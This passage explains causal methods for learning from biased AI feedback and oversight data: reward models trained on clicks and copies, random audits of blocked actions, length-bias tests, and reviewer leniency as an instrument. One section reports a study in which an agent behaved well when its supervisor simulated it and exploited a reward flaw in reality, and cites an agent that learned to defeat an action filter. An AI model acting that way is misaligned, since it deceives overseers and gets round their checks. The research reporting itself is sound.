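Chatbot users make a similar choice when they decide whether to rate a reply. In *CausalRM*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) propose training reward models on users' clicks, copies and upvotes, which are cheaper than paid comparisons. They note that this feedback contains mistakes and that users mostly respond to replies they feel strongly about, so the rated replies differ from the rest.

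CausalRM corrects for the second difficulty by using propensities, the probabilities that users will give feedback on particular replies. It gives more weight to a rating on a reply that users seldom rate, because that reply stands in for many similar ones that nobody rated.

Suppose a chatbot gives 800 everyday replies and 200 replies about health. Users like 90% of the everyday replies and 40% of the health replies, so they like 80% overall. But they rate only 5% of the everyday replies and 50% of the health replies.

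| | Replies | Rated | Rated and liked | Weight of each rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 800 | 40 | 36 | 1 / 0.05 = 20 |
| Health | 200 | 100 | 40 | 1 / 0.5 = 2 |

The unweighted average of the ratings is 76 out of 140, or 54%. Applying the weights gives 36 × 20 + 40 × 2 = 800 liked replies out of 1,000, or 80%, which is the correct figure.

In general, let *v* be the quantity the developer wants to average over all *N* replies. It could be whether the user liked a reply, as in the table, or the penalty a reward model pays for predicting that opinion badly. *T* is 1 if the user gave feedback and 0 otherwise, and *p* is the propensity. The weighted estimate is:

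(1/*N*) Σ *T v* / *p*, summed over all replies

This estimate is unstable when the propensity is small. If users rate only one in 1,000 replies of some kind, each rating counts 1,000 times, so one careless click can noticeably shift the result.

The doubly robust estimator reduces this instability by adding a prediction *v̂* for every reply, rated or not:

(1/*N*) Σ [*v̂* + *T* (*v* − *v̂*) / *p*], summed over all replies

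This is the calibration estimate for automated judges with an extra weight of 1/*p*, because users don't rate replies at random. Suppose a model predicts that users like 85% of everyday replies and 50% of health replies, for an average of 78%. Users liked 36 of the rated everyday replies, 2 more than the model predicted, and 40 of the rated health replies, 10 fewer than it predicted. With a weight of 20 for everyday replies and 2 for health replies, the correction is (2 × 20 − 10 × 2) / 1,000, or 2 points, which raises the estimate to 80%.

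The method is called doubly robust because it gives the right answer on average if either the propensities or the predictions are right. If the model had correctly predicted 90% and 40%, the differences would have been zero and the weights would not have mattered. If both the propensities and the predictions are wrong, the estimate can be wrong.

### Careless clicks

For the mistakes in the feedback, CausalRM changes the training penalty to account for how errors arise. A common correction of this type uses two error rates. Let *a* be the probability that the data record a liked reply as disliked, and *b* the probability of the opposite mistake. If ℓ₁ is the model's penalty when the true label is "liked" and ℓ₀ its penalty when the true label is "disliked", the corrected penalties are:

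- for a recorded "liked": [(1 − *b*) ℓ₁ − *a* ℓ₀] / (1 − *a* − *b*)
- for a recorded "disliked": [(1 − *a*) ℓ₀ − *b* ℓ₁] / (1 − *a* − *b*)

With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.2, the penalty is 1.14ℓ₁ − 0.14ℓ₀ for a recorded "liked" and 1.29ℓ₀ − 0.29ℓ₁ for a recorded "disliked". A reply that the user truly liked gets the first penalty 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time. The average is ℓ₁, the same penalty the reply would get if there were no recording mistakes.

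The developer has to know or estimate the error rates, and paid raters' usual checks are hard to apply to users. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, note that a company can't slip golden questions into users' own conversations. They suggest showing each user pairs of replies from a stronger and a weaker model. If careful users prefer the stronger model with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η, between 0 and 1, will choose it with probability:

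½ + η(μ − ½)

Someone who clicks at random (η = 0) will choose the stronger model half the time. Cai and Li estimate each user's attentiveness from past choices and discard labels from inattentive users. Choices alone are not enough to estimate attentiveness, because a fully attentive user with μ = 0.6 and a careless one with μ = 1 and η = 0.2 would both choose the stronger model 60% of the time. They therefore suggest having experts label a few dozen comparisons to estimate μ. But a careful user who prefers the weaker model's style may still look careless and have their labels discarded.

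Language models trained with CausalRM's reward models reportedly improved by 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, two safety benchmarks. These gains are large, but they don't show whether the propensities captured users' real reasons for responding.

### When silence is the only negative feedback

Copying a reply is a sign that the user liked it, but there is no corresponding action for disliking it. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called ImplicitRM, which assumes that a user copies a reply only if they like it and are "active", meaning inclined to copy things they like. An uncopied reply therefore belongs to one of three groups: liked by a passive user, disliked by an active user, or disliked by a passive user.

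ImplicitRM estimates the probability *m* that the user likes a reply and the probability *t* that the user is active. The probability that an uncopied reply was nevertheless liked is then:

*m*(1 − *t*) / (1 − *mt*)

Suppose a reply has a 60% chance of being liked, but the user doesn't copy it. If the reply answers a factual question and *t* is 0.9, the chance that the user liked it drops to 13%. If it is casual chat and *t* is 0.1, the chance drops only to 57%, because people rarely copy chat. Training uses these probabilities instead of firm labels and repeatedly updates *m* and *t*.

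The researchers tested this on three public datasets by hiding the true ratings and simulating which replies users would copy. The table gives R², the share of the variation in true preferences that each reward model explained.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat uncopied replies as disliked | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| The same, with propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
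| The same, with the doubly robust estimator | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Best competing method on each dataset | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

The basic forms of weighting helped little and sometimes made results worse, since they cannot correct labels that record silence as dislike. ImplicitRM's advantage was largest when users rarely acted. On UltraFeedback, it beat the simplest method by about 0.65 when users copied 10% of the replies they liked, and by 0.10 when they copied 90%. When the researchers used the reward models to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, it scored 0.84 on HarmBench with the simplest method and 0.93 with ImplicitRM.

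Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that the training penalty is unbiased if the estimated group probabilities are correct. This condition is hard to meet because the copy rate depends only on the product *mt*. A reply with *m* = 0.9 and *t* = 0.1 has the same 9% chance of being copied as one with *m* = 0.1 and *t* = 0.9. Other information is needed to distinguish a popular reply that people rarely copy from an unpopular one that its few admirers nearly always copy. The simulations show that the method can work, but real users may behave differently. They may also copy a reply even if they dislike it, for example to show a friend how bad it is.

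### Hidden reasons and missing overlap

Propensity weighting assumes that the records contain every reason for the decision that is also related to the outcome. In the chatbot example, suppose users rate 2.5% of the everyday replies they like and 27.5% of those they dislike. They still rate 40 of the 800, so the estimated propensity remains 5%, but only 18 of the ratings are positive. The weighted estimate for everyday replies falls to 18 × 20 / 800 = 45%, although users like 90% of them. The doubly robust estimator fails in the same way if its predictions come from the same ratings.

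The oversight log has this problem if overseers let through the safest A actions for reasons they don't record. Each of the 50 A actions that go ahead has a weight of 1 / 0.05 = 20. If 10 of them cause harm, the weighted total is 200, which is correct. If only one does, the total is 20, and the estimated harm rate is 2% instead of 20%.

Weighting also requires overlap, which would be missing if overseers stopped every type A action. The propensity for type A would then be zero, and the weight would be 1/0. Software would not report an error, because it would have no type A actions to weight. It would produce an estimate based only on type B.

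Overlap fails most often where overseers are most certain. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the assumption is rarely reasonable for selective labels, because people never let through cases that seem obviously bad to them. A developer could label all of those cases "harmful", but the monitor would then learn the overseers' judgment and treat any harmless action that they always stop as harmful.

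*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies the best trade-offs between accuracy and fairness that a model could achieve. If both assumptions hold (overlap and no hidden reasons), the data determine those trade-offs exactly. When the decision-maker saw something missing from the records, the paper obtains only partial results, and only for certain ways of counting errors. According to *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022), ignoring hidden reasons leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations, so a test on the same records may not reveal the mistake.

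### Random audits and simulated runs

A developer can create overlap by randomly overruling some of the overseers' decisions. Suppose the overseers decide as before, but a computer then runs a random tenth of the type A actions they stop. If 190 of the 950 stopped actions are harmful, about 19 of the 95 that are run will cause harm. Each of those harms counts ten times because only a tenth of the stopped actions were run. Adding the 10 harms from the 50 allowed actions gives an estimate for type A of 10 + 19 × 10 = 200 harms in 1,000 attempts.

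The estimate would also be right on average if the overseers had let through only the safest actions. If there were one harm among the 50 actions let through and 199 among the 950 stopped, the audit would find about 20 of the 199, giving an estimate of about 201. The overseers' reasons no longer matter, because the developer set the probability of an audit and so knows it exactly. The remaining uncertainty comes from the small sample. With 95 audited actions, the margin of error for the harm rate among stopped actions is about 8 percentage points.

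The audit in this example causes about 19 harms that the overseers would have prevented. That might be acceptable for a folder that the developer can restore from a backup, but not for a payment or a patient's treatment. Developers can reduce the harm by auditing dangerous actions less often, as long as every action still has some chance of being audited and they weight the results to account for the different audit rates.

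Randomization can also narrow the range of possible harm rates without letting through any action a reviewer wanted to stop. D'Amour describes a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that compares two ways of making decisions in a randomized trial. Suppose a developer randomly assigns each action to one of two review teams with different checklists. Out of every 100 actions it reviews, the first team approves 48 that prove harmless and 2 that prove harmful, and the second approves 45 harmless and 10 harmful. The two groups of actions are alike on average, so at least 48 in 100 must be harmless and at least 10 must be harmful. If nobody stopped anything, the harm rate would therefore be between 10% and 52%. The first team's results alone would give a range of 2% to 52%, and the second's 10% to 55%.

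When an action is too dangerous to audit, a developer can run it in a simulated environment, such as a copy of the file system with no connection to customers. This provides an outcome for every stopped action, including kinds that overseers always stop, but it shows only the harms the simulation can represent. Deleting a folder from the copy reveals which programs stop working, but not that a lawyer needed one of the files the following week. Developers could check the simulation by running approved actions in it and comparing the results with what really happened, although agreement on safe actions doesn't guarantee agreement on dangerous ones.

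An audited chatbot would ask a random sample of users for their opinion. Random sampling keeps the company from influencing which replies get a feedback request, but users can still answer or ignore the request for hidden reasons.

### Agents that learn from being overridden

Overseers' interventions can distort what a model learns about its actions. An agent that keeps learning while people supervise it may also learn about the interventions themselves. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) examines this for several reinforcement learning algorithms when the action carried out may differ from the one the agent chose.

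Q-learning estimates how much reward each action leads to in each situation. It adds the immediate reward to the value of the best action available next, whether or not a supervisor would allow that action. Langlois and Everitt prove that it therefore learns to behave as if nobody intervened. A variant of another algorithm, Sarsa, instead uses the next action actually carried out, so it learns to avoid situations that lead to interventions. Evolution strategies test whole patterns of behavior and keep those with the highest total reward, so they can learn any behavior that prevents an intervention.

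Agents in the experiment could do a task in a simulation or for real. In either place, they could complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing it properly earned 0 points in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earned 1 and 3. When an agent chose reality, a supervisor first simulated its behavior. If the agent exploited the flaw in that simulation, the supervisor ended the real task and the agent lost 3 points.

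| Algorithm | Where it chose to work | What it did in simulation | What it tried in reality | Reward for this choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploited the flaw | Exploited the flaw | −3 |
| Sarsa, using the actions carried out | Simulation | Exploited the flaw | Exploited the flaw | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completed the task | Exploited the flaw | 3 |

Each algorithm's result was the same in all 100 of its training runs. Evolution strategies produced an agent that behaved well when the supervisor simulated it and cheated afterward. Langlois and Everitt consider the Q-learning agent arguably preferable despite its low reward, because its cheating is obvious to the supervisor. The result also shows a limit of using simulated runs as audits, which is that they can show what a given action would do, but an agent trained this way may not choose the same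 actions in reality.

An algorithm that ignores interventions can also fail to avoid harmful changes to its actions. In another test, an agent could pick up a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. The algorithms that left their off switch alone also drank the whisky, because they ignored anything that changed their actions. Langlois and Everitt note that Q-learning would have learned to avoid the whisky if the training data had recorded the action the agent chose instead of the one carried out. So the way a developer logs an override affects what the agent learns from it. Their proof for Q-learning also requires a form of overlap, in which every action is carried out many times in every situation. An agent cannot learn the value of an action that a supervisor always replaces.

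These were tiny simulated worlds. Developers also now train language models mostly with other algorithms, such as GRPO, which Wang, Yang and colleagues used in their safety tests. If a low score follows each intervention, this kind of training rewards anything that avoids intervention, so the evolution strategies are probably a better guide to its effects than Q-learning is.

With the rewards from the experiment, an agent that actually exploits the flaw and gets caught with probability *q* earns 3(1 − *q*) − 3*q* = 3 − 6*q* on average, which is more than the 2 points for honest work whenever *q* is below 1/6. An agent that gets caught 95% of the time would earn more by working honestly, but it would earn even more if it learned to hide the exploit. Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier case, reported by Saunders and colleagues, in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated an automated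 filter on its actions.

A developer might drop every interrupted run from the training data so that interventions never lower the agent's reward, but training would then favor cheating even if the supervisor caught 95% of it. The only exploits left in the data would be the ones the supervisor missed, and each of those earns 3 points, compared with 2 for honest work.

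## Comparing cases handled for the same reason

To reduce confounding by indication, epidemiologists often replace the untreated group with people who started a different drug for the same condition. Doctors saw a reason to treat everyone in both groups, so the groups should have more similar prospects.

### Starting one drug or starting another

*Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology* (Her, Rouette and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the active-comparator, new-user design. The active comparator is the second drug. A new user is someone who took neither drug for a set period, such as 12 months, before starting one of them. Researchers record each patient's health before the first prescription and count outcomes from then on.

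The starting point matters because people who have taken a drug for years are mostly people who tolerate it. Suppose 100 people start a drug and 10 have a serious reaction in the first month. A study that enrolls current users six months later will mostly miss those 10, and the drug will look safer than it is. Early studies of women on hormone replacement therapy suggested that it protected the heart, but a large randomized trial found more cardiovascular events among women who started it than among those who started a placebo. Baumeister and colleagues note that observational studies of new users also contradicted the early result.

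*Associations of potentially inappropriate medications in older adults with mortality and hospitalizations* (Degen and Schöttker, 2025) shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. It uses records from UK Biobank, a large British health study, to examine drugs that an expert list rates as unsuitable for older people.

| Comparison | Risk of death within a year (hazard ratio) | 95% interval |
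|---|---|---|
| People already taking an unsuitable drug, against people taking none | 1.01 | 0.83–1.24 |
| People starting an unsuitable drug, against people starting a suitable one for any condition | 1.57 | 1.24–2.00 |
| People starting an unsuitable drug, against people starting a suitable one for the same condition | 1.23 | 0.80–1.89 |

In the second row, the researchers adjusted for 41 recorded characteristics, but they could still have been comparing someone starting a drug for dementia with someone starting a drug for high blood pressure. Matching people by condition removed more than half of the apparent excess risk. But the matched analysis included only 132 deaths, and its interval contains both 1 and 1.57. It also left out conditions for which the researchers could not find good matches, including dementia, so part of the change may come from studying different patients.

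A study of heartburn drugs in Hong Kong gives a clearer result. In *Proton pump inhibitors and myocardial infarction*, Chui, Cheung and colleagues (2022) compared each patient's risk of a heart attack in the two weeks after a prescription with the same patient's risk at other times. The risk was 2.30 times as high after a prescription for a proton pump inhibitor and 2.46 times as high after one for an H2 blocker, another type of heartburn drug, which has no known way of causing heart attacks. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.93, with a 95% interval of 0.65 to 1.35. A heart attack can feel like indigestion at first, so doctors had probably given both drugs to some people whose heart attacks had already begun.

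### When the second drug is a fair comparison

The comparison works only if doctors prescribe the two drugs for the same condition, at similar severity, and have a real choice between them. If they save a new drug for their sickest patients, the original bias returns in a weaker form, so Her and colleagues recommend adjusting for any remaining differences. When a treatment has no suitable alternative, researchers can compare it with a drug for an unrelated condition. This may balance the groups' frailty or use of health care, but it may not remove confounding by indication.

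Even a fair comparison gives only the risk relative to the comparator. Wicherski, Peltner and colleagues (2025), in *Fluoroquinolones and the risk of aortic aneurysm or dissection*, compared the risk of bulges and tears in the body's main artery between fluoroquinolones and seven other classes of antibiotics. The hazard ratio was 1.86 against tetracyclines, 1.52 against macrolides and 1.23 against cephalosporins, and fluoroquinolones showed no increase against two other classes. None of these figures gives the risk compared with taking no antibiotic. Langan and colleagues suggest using several comparators to see whether the estimate changes. Here it changed a great deal, perhaps because the comparators have different effects or because doctors use them for different infections.

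A comparison drug that protects patients can make the other drug look worse than it is. *Overcoming time-varying confounding in self-controlled case series with active comparators* (Schultze, Brown and colleagues, 2024) studied two types of diabetes drug. Fractures were 1.50 times as frequent while patients took thiazolidinediones and 0.70 times as frequent while they took sulfonylureas, so the ratio between the drugs was 2.14. The researchers recommend publishing the separate figures with the ratio so that readers can see how each drug contributes to it.

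The comparison can also hide real harm. If two drugs each double the risk of the same side effect, the ratio between them is 1 and the side effect doesn't show up in the results. Coste, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the Self‐Controlled Case Series With Active Comparators for Drug Safety*, measured how often a method of this type misses real harm. They screened US insurance claims for side effects of seven antibiotics, comparing each patient's risk in the 30 days after a prescription with the same patient's risk at other times. They checked the results against drug labels.

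| Patients under commercial insurance | No comparator | Amoxicillin as comparator |
|---|---|---|
| Known side effects that the method detected (sensitivity) | 73% | 45% |
| Other outcomes that it correctly cleared (specificity) | 68% | 84% |

The comparator cut the rate of false alarms from 32% to 16% but raised the rate of missed side effects from 27% to 55%. Among older patients on Medicare, with the antibiotic cefalexin as the comparator, specificity rose from 62% to 86% and sensitivity fell from 72% to 36%. Coste and colleagues attribute much of the loss to the comparators, which were themselves associated with a higher risk of most outcomes. They conclude that active comparators are more useful for testing a particular suspicion than for screening many drugs at once.

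### Two responses to the same prompt

Preference data already contain a comparison of this kind, because the rater chooses between two responses to one prompt. To see what this achieves, suppose a reward model's score for response *a* to prompt *x* has three parts:

*r*(*x*, *a*) = *p*(*x*) + *q*(*a*) + *s*(*x*, *a*)

Here *p* is what the prompt adds to the score of any response, *q* is what the response adds whatever the prompt, and *s* depends on the combination. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores:

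*r*(*x*, *a*) − *r*(*x*, *b*) = [*q*(*a*) − *q*(*b*)] + [*s*(*x*, *a*) − *s*(*x*, *b*)]

The prompt's contribution, *p*(*x*), cancels out, so a pleasant topic that raises both scores equally doesn't affect the predicted choice. It doesn't cancel out when replies are rated one at a time. If users upvote replies about holidays more than replies about taxes, a model trained on the upvotes may learn to score replies by their topic.

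Two kinds of difference remain. The first comes from features of the responses. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures several, including length, the number of paragraphs, bold text and exclamation marks. The second comes from combinations of prompt and response, as when a reward model may favor a response that repeats words from the prompt. The medical experts who asked about niche topics and liked jargon also affect this second kind, because their taste changes how much jargon affects the score on those topics.

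The parallel with drug studies is an interpretation. The papers on reward models described below do not rely on it, but they do provide methods for isolating the features that don't cancel.

### Rewriting a response twice

A developer may want to know how much a reward model's score would change if a response differed in only one attribute, such as length. The simplest approach is to compare the average scores of long and short responses, but the long ones may also be better. Another is to ask a language model to change only that attribute, as in the earlier test of lists and jargon, but it will probably change other things too, such as spelling or tone.

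Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting the response a second time to restore the original attribute. They then compare the two rewrites and leave out the original. In one test, they asked whether a reward model cared if a film review started with a vowel, which should make no difference. They added typos only to the reviews that did start with a vowel. One review received these scores:

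| Version | Starts with a vowel | Has typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Starting with a vowel has no effect on the score, but comparing the original with the first rewrite makes it seem to lower the score by 2 points. That difference comes from the typos, which the rewriter, GPT-4o, corrected without being asked. Comparing the two rewrites gives the right answer, zero, because both texts have been through the rewriter, much as both groups in a drug study have seen a doctor and received a prescription.

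RATE averages such differences over many responses, always subtracting the score of the version without the attribute from the score of the version with it. Reber and colleagues prove that the average is unbiased, assuming that the rewriter's unwanted changes follow the same pattern in both directions and that they add the same amount to the score whether or not the attribute is present. The first assumption would fail if the rewriter made texts more cheerful only when lengthening them.

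As the researchers added more typos to the reviews that started with a vowel, RATE's estimate stayed near zero while the estimates from simple averages and single rewrites became more negative. They also tested a program that classifies reviews as positive or negative, so length should not affect its output. When they selected reviews so that the long ones were more often positive, simple averages showed a strong effect of length, while RATE's estimate again stayed near zero.

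For several leading reward models, simple averages showed a much larger effect of length than RATE did. The researchers conclude that reported "length bias" may come mainly from the evaluation data. One of these models was built to correct another's biases, including its preference for length. The RATE estimates suggested that it had improved less than simple averages implied and might now penalize complexity.

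*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports correlations of about 0.27 and 0.30 between length and score in two reward models that their developers had trained to have no length bias. These correlations could mean that the training failed or that the longer answers in the test were better.

Nobody has an objective standard for the quality of RATE's rewrites, so researchers have to read samples and judge for themselves. RATE also measures only the reward model, not the language model that a developer trains with it.

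### Pairs matched on length or content

Rewrites can also serve as training data. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) started with comparisons that the longer response had won. They used GPT-4o-mini to write versions of each response with the same meaning but a different length, and versions with the same length but different content, for instance with details removed.

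They first used the content-matched versions to look for length bias. They flagged a comparison as biased if a small reward model reversed its choice in more than half of the tests that changed only length. They flagged 47% of 49,861 comparisons. This figure doesn't show how often people choose a response for its length, because the choices came from a model and the sample included only comparisons that the longer response had won.

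The researchers then made new training pairs from the flagged comparisons. Suppose the model preferred a long response A to a short response B, but preferred B once the rewriter had cut A to B's length. The researchers would add the shortened A and B as a new pair, with B as the winner. They would also pair A with an equally long version with worse content, with A as the winner. These pairs include combinations that are rare in ordinary preference data, such as a short response with full content.

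| | Original reward model | After training on the new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when people had preferred a much shorter reply | 24.9% | 49.3% |
| Accuracy on ordinary chat (RewardBench) | 71.8% | 49.1% |
| Average accuracy on RewardBench | 48.6% | 50.6% |
| Length-adjusted win rate of a language model trained with it | 19.0% | 37.2% |

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time in the first three rows. The new pairs stopped the reward model from favoring long replies, but it was still no better than chance at picking the reply people preferred. The last row is more encouraging. The language model's replies became 45% shorter on average, and its length-adjusted win rate against Llama 2, a larger model, nearly doubled. Without that adjustment, the win rate rose only from 28.5% to 32.6%.

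The problem that RATE corrects may also affect these pairs, since many of them compare a rewritten response with an original one. Kim and colleagues checked that the rewrites kept their meaning, but this check can miss changes in tone or grammar. In the example of A and B, the rewritten response is the rejected one in both new pairs, so a reward model could fit them by learning to give GPT-4o-mini's style lower scores. Rewriting both responses would make this less likely.

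Controlled rewrites can also test a finished reward model. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) used three rewrites of each preferred response to separate the effects of length and topic, and found that its own models' scores were sensitive to topic but not to length.

Sometimes raters have good reason to want a longer answer. Lamparth and colleagues cite experiments in which balancing the lengths of responses in the training data lowered a reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failure rate on prompts where raters favored the longer response.

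### Comparing flagged answers with each other

The same design could help developers learn from oversight data. This application is a proposal rather than a published method, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose reviewers check 10,000 answers from an AI system and flag 1,000 as doubtful. They fully rewrite half of the flagged answers and add a brief comment to each of the others. The system then uses the comments to revise those answers. The developer later finds out which answers failed.

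| | Answers | Failed later |
|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 360 (4%) |
| Flagged and fully rewritten | 500 | 60 (12%) |
| Flagged and given a brief comment | 500 | 90 (18%) |

Rewritten answers are better compared with answers that received a comment than with unflagged ones, because reviewers had doubts about both flagged groups. Comparing them with unflagged answers makes correction look harmful, since rewritten answers failed three times as often. If the two flagged groups were equally difficult, rewriting prevented about 6 failures per 100 answers compared with commenting. The data don't show whether either response was better than leaving a flagged answer alone. If comments confused the system and caused failures, rewriting would look beneficial even if it only avoided that harm.

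The comparison is also misleading if reviewers prefer to rewrite the easier cases. Suppose half of the flagged answers are easy and fail 10% of the time, half are hard and fail 20% of the time, and the reviewers' response doesn't change either rate.

| | Rewritten | Failed | Given a comment | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 400 | 40 | 100 | 10 |
| Hard | 100 | 20 | 400 | 80 |
| All | 500 | 60 (12%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

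The totals are the same as before, although rewriting now has no effect. If the logs record difficulty, the developer can discover this by comparing answers within each row. But if reviewers rewrote only easy answers and commented only on hard ones, no row would contain both kinds of feedback to compare. If reviewers instead saved full rewrites for the worst answers, the 6-point difference would understate the benefit of rewriting.

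The developer also has to start counting failures at the same point for both groups, when the reviewer decides what to do. Suppose rewriting takes two days, and 25 of the 60 failures in the rewritten group happen before the rewrite is finished. An analyst who includes only finished rewrites in the rewritten group, and puts the other 25 answers in the comment group, will find failure rates of 7% and 22% instead of 12% and 18%. Rewriting then looks much more effective than it was, because an answer counted as rewritten only if it went two days without failing.

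Before reviewers choose how to respond to a flagged answer, the developer could ask them to mark it if either response would be reasonable. Comparing only the marked answers would be fairer, and choosing between the two responses by coin toss would remove the remaining influence of the reviewers' judgment. The result would apply only to these answers, and might not hold for those that reviewers felt sure needed a rewrite.

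## Using differences between reviewers as an instrumental variable

The reasons reviewers send answers back confound any comparison of returned answers with the rest. But chance often decides which reviewer gets an answer, and some reviewers send back far more than others. An analyst can therefore compare answers by reviewer instead of by decision. The reviewer is then an instrumental variable, or instrument, which is something that affects the decision, affects the outcome only through the decision, and shares no causes with the outcome.

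### Doctors who favor one drug

Two doctors may give different drugs to the same kind of patient because each has a favorite, so a patient's drug depends partly on which doctor they see. Medical databases don't record these preferences, but they do show what each doctor prescribed to the previous patient, which is a clue to what the doctor prefers.

In an early test of this idea, Brookhart and colleagues (2006) studied COX-2 inhibitors, painkillers developed to be easier on the stomach. Doctors tended to give these drugs to patients who were already prone to stomach trouble, as Walker, Sanderson and colleagues (2024) explain in *Reading and conducting instrumental variable studies*. Conventional regression showed little difference in stomach complications between COX-2 inhibitors and older painkillers. When Brookhart and colleagues used the doctor's previous prescription as an instrument,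 they found fewer complications with COX-2 inhibitors, as randomized trials had.

Davies, Gunnell and colleagues (2013), in *Physicians' prescribing preferences were a potential instrument for patients' actual prescriptions*, applied the method to two types of antidepressant, tricyclics and SSRIs, using the records of 886,735 British patients and 6,555 doctors. Doctors whose previous prescription was a tricyclic were 14.9 percentage points more likely to prescribe one to the next patient. For paroxetine, an SSRI, the corresponding figure was 27.7 points.

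The patients who received the two types of drug were very different. Those on tricyclics were 21.3 percentage points more likely to be over 40. When the researchers instead grouped patients by what their doctor had prescribed to the previous patient, the gap was only 2.5 points. A summary measure of imbalance across all the recorded characteristics fell by 83%.

That figure makes the improvement look larger than it is. The doctor's preference changes the drug for only about 15 patients in 100, so the method divides any difference in outcomes by 0.149, which also magnifies the effect of any remaining imbalance. The 2.5-point gap in age therefore causes as much bias as a gap of about 17 points would in an ordinary comparison, which is not much smaller than 21.3. For 3 of the 12 characteristics, including earlier self-harm, the instrument might have made the bias worse, although the original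 differences were small.

The researchers then compared how many patients died by suicide or went to hospital for self-harm within three months. This happened to about 15 in every 10,000 patients.

| Method | Extra cases per 100 patients on tricyclics | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | −0.11 | −0.14 to −0.08 |
| Propensity scores | −0.05 | −0.08 to −0.03 |
| Instrument: the doctor's last prescription | −0.04 | −0.21 to 0.13 |
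| Instrument: the doctor's last seven prescriptions | −0.10 | −0.20 to 0.01 |

With the last prescription as the instrument, the interval is nearly six times as wide as with ordinary regression. It is compatible both with no confounding and with tricyclics nearly doubling the risk. Using seven prescriptions narrows the interval, but it still includes zero.

### Strict and lenient judges

Economists use the same method with officials who decide cases. *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025) lists bail judges, patent examiners, loan officers and child welfare investigators among the people whose decisions researchers have studied this way. Courts and agencies often assign cases at random or by rotation, so a strict judge and a lenient one should receive similar cases.

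Their main example is whether a patent makes a startup more inventive. Startups that win patents may already have had better scientists, so comparing them with startups that were refused could exaggerate the benefit. Comparing startups that were assigned a lenient examiner with those assigned a strict one avoids this. In a reanalysis of an earlier study, Goldsmith-Pinkham and his co-authors confirmed that winning a patent led to more patent applications, approvals and citations later, though the size of the effect depended on the statistical method.

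Random assignment alone does not make the design valid. Coulibaly, Hsu and colleagues (2024) developed a test of the design's assumptions in *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* and applied it to court data from an earlier study. The test rejected the assumptions for robbery, drug selling and drug possession.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer randomly assigns half of an AI system's 10,000 answers to strict reviewers and half to lenient ones. The strict reviewers send back 60% of the answers they review for revision, and the lenient reviewers send back 30%. The developer later finds that 14% of the answers in the strict half failed, compared with 17% in the lenient half.

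The Wald estimator divides the difference in outcomes by the difference in decisions. If *Z* is 1 for a strict reviewer and 0 for a lenient one, *D* is 1 if the reviewer sends the answer back, and *Y* is 1 if the answer fails, the estimate is:

(E[*Y* | *Z* = 1] − E[*Y* | *Z* = 0]) / (E[*D* | *Z* = 1] − E[*D* | *Z* = 0]) = (14% − 17%) / (60% − 30%) = −3/30 = −0.10

Strict reviewers sent back 30 more answers in every 100 than lenient reviewers did, and 3 fewer in every 100 failed. Sending an answer back therefore lowered its chance of failure by 10 percentage points.

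A comparison of returned answers with the rest points the other way, because 20% of the returned answers failed and only about 12% of the others did. The following breakdown, which the developer can't observe directly, is consistent with all of these figures:

| Answers in each half | Number | Failures with strict reviewers | Failures with lenient reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reviewer would return | 1,500 | 375 | 375 |
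| Only strict reviewers would return | 1,500 | 150 | 300 |
| No reviewer would return | 2,000 | 175 | 175 |
| All | 5,000 | 700 (14%) | 850 (17%) |

The two halves differ only in the second row, where sending answers back cut the failure rate from 20% to 10%. The estimate applies only to these answers. It doesn't show how much revision helped the worst answers, since every reviewer returned them, or whether it would help the best ones. Goldsmith-Pinkham and his co-authors use the term "compliers" for cases like those in the second row, where the decision depends on who makes it.

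The same arithmetic can estimate some outcomes that we don't observe because reviewers blocked the actions. If lenient reviewers allow 30 more of every 100 agent actions than strict reviewers do, and 3 more of every 100 cause harm, then about 10% of the actions that only strict reviewers block would have caused harm.

### Four assumptions and what data can show

The result depends on four assumptions:

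| Assumption | Meaning in the example | What the data can show |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Strict reviewers send back more answers | Whether it holds |
| Independence | Nothing that affects failure also affects who reviews an answer | Imbalances in recorded features, but not in unrecorded ones |
| Exclusion | The reviewer affects failure only by deciding whether to send the answer back | Some violations, but never that it holds |
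| Monotonicity | Strict reviewers would return every answer that lenient reviewers return | Some violations, but usually not that it holds |

The first three assumptions define an instrument. Walker and colleagues explain that without a fourth, the data give only a range for the effect, usually a very wide one. The fourth is often monotonicity, but analysts can instead assume that the decision has the same effect in every case. If the first three hold, the difference between 14% and 17% is evidence that sending answers back affects failure, even without a fourth assumption to estimate the size of the effect.

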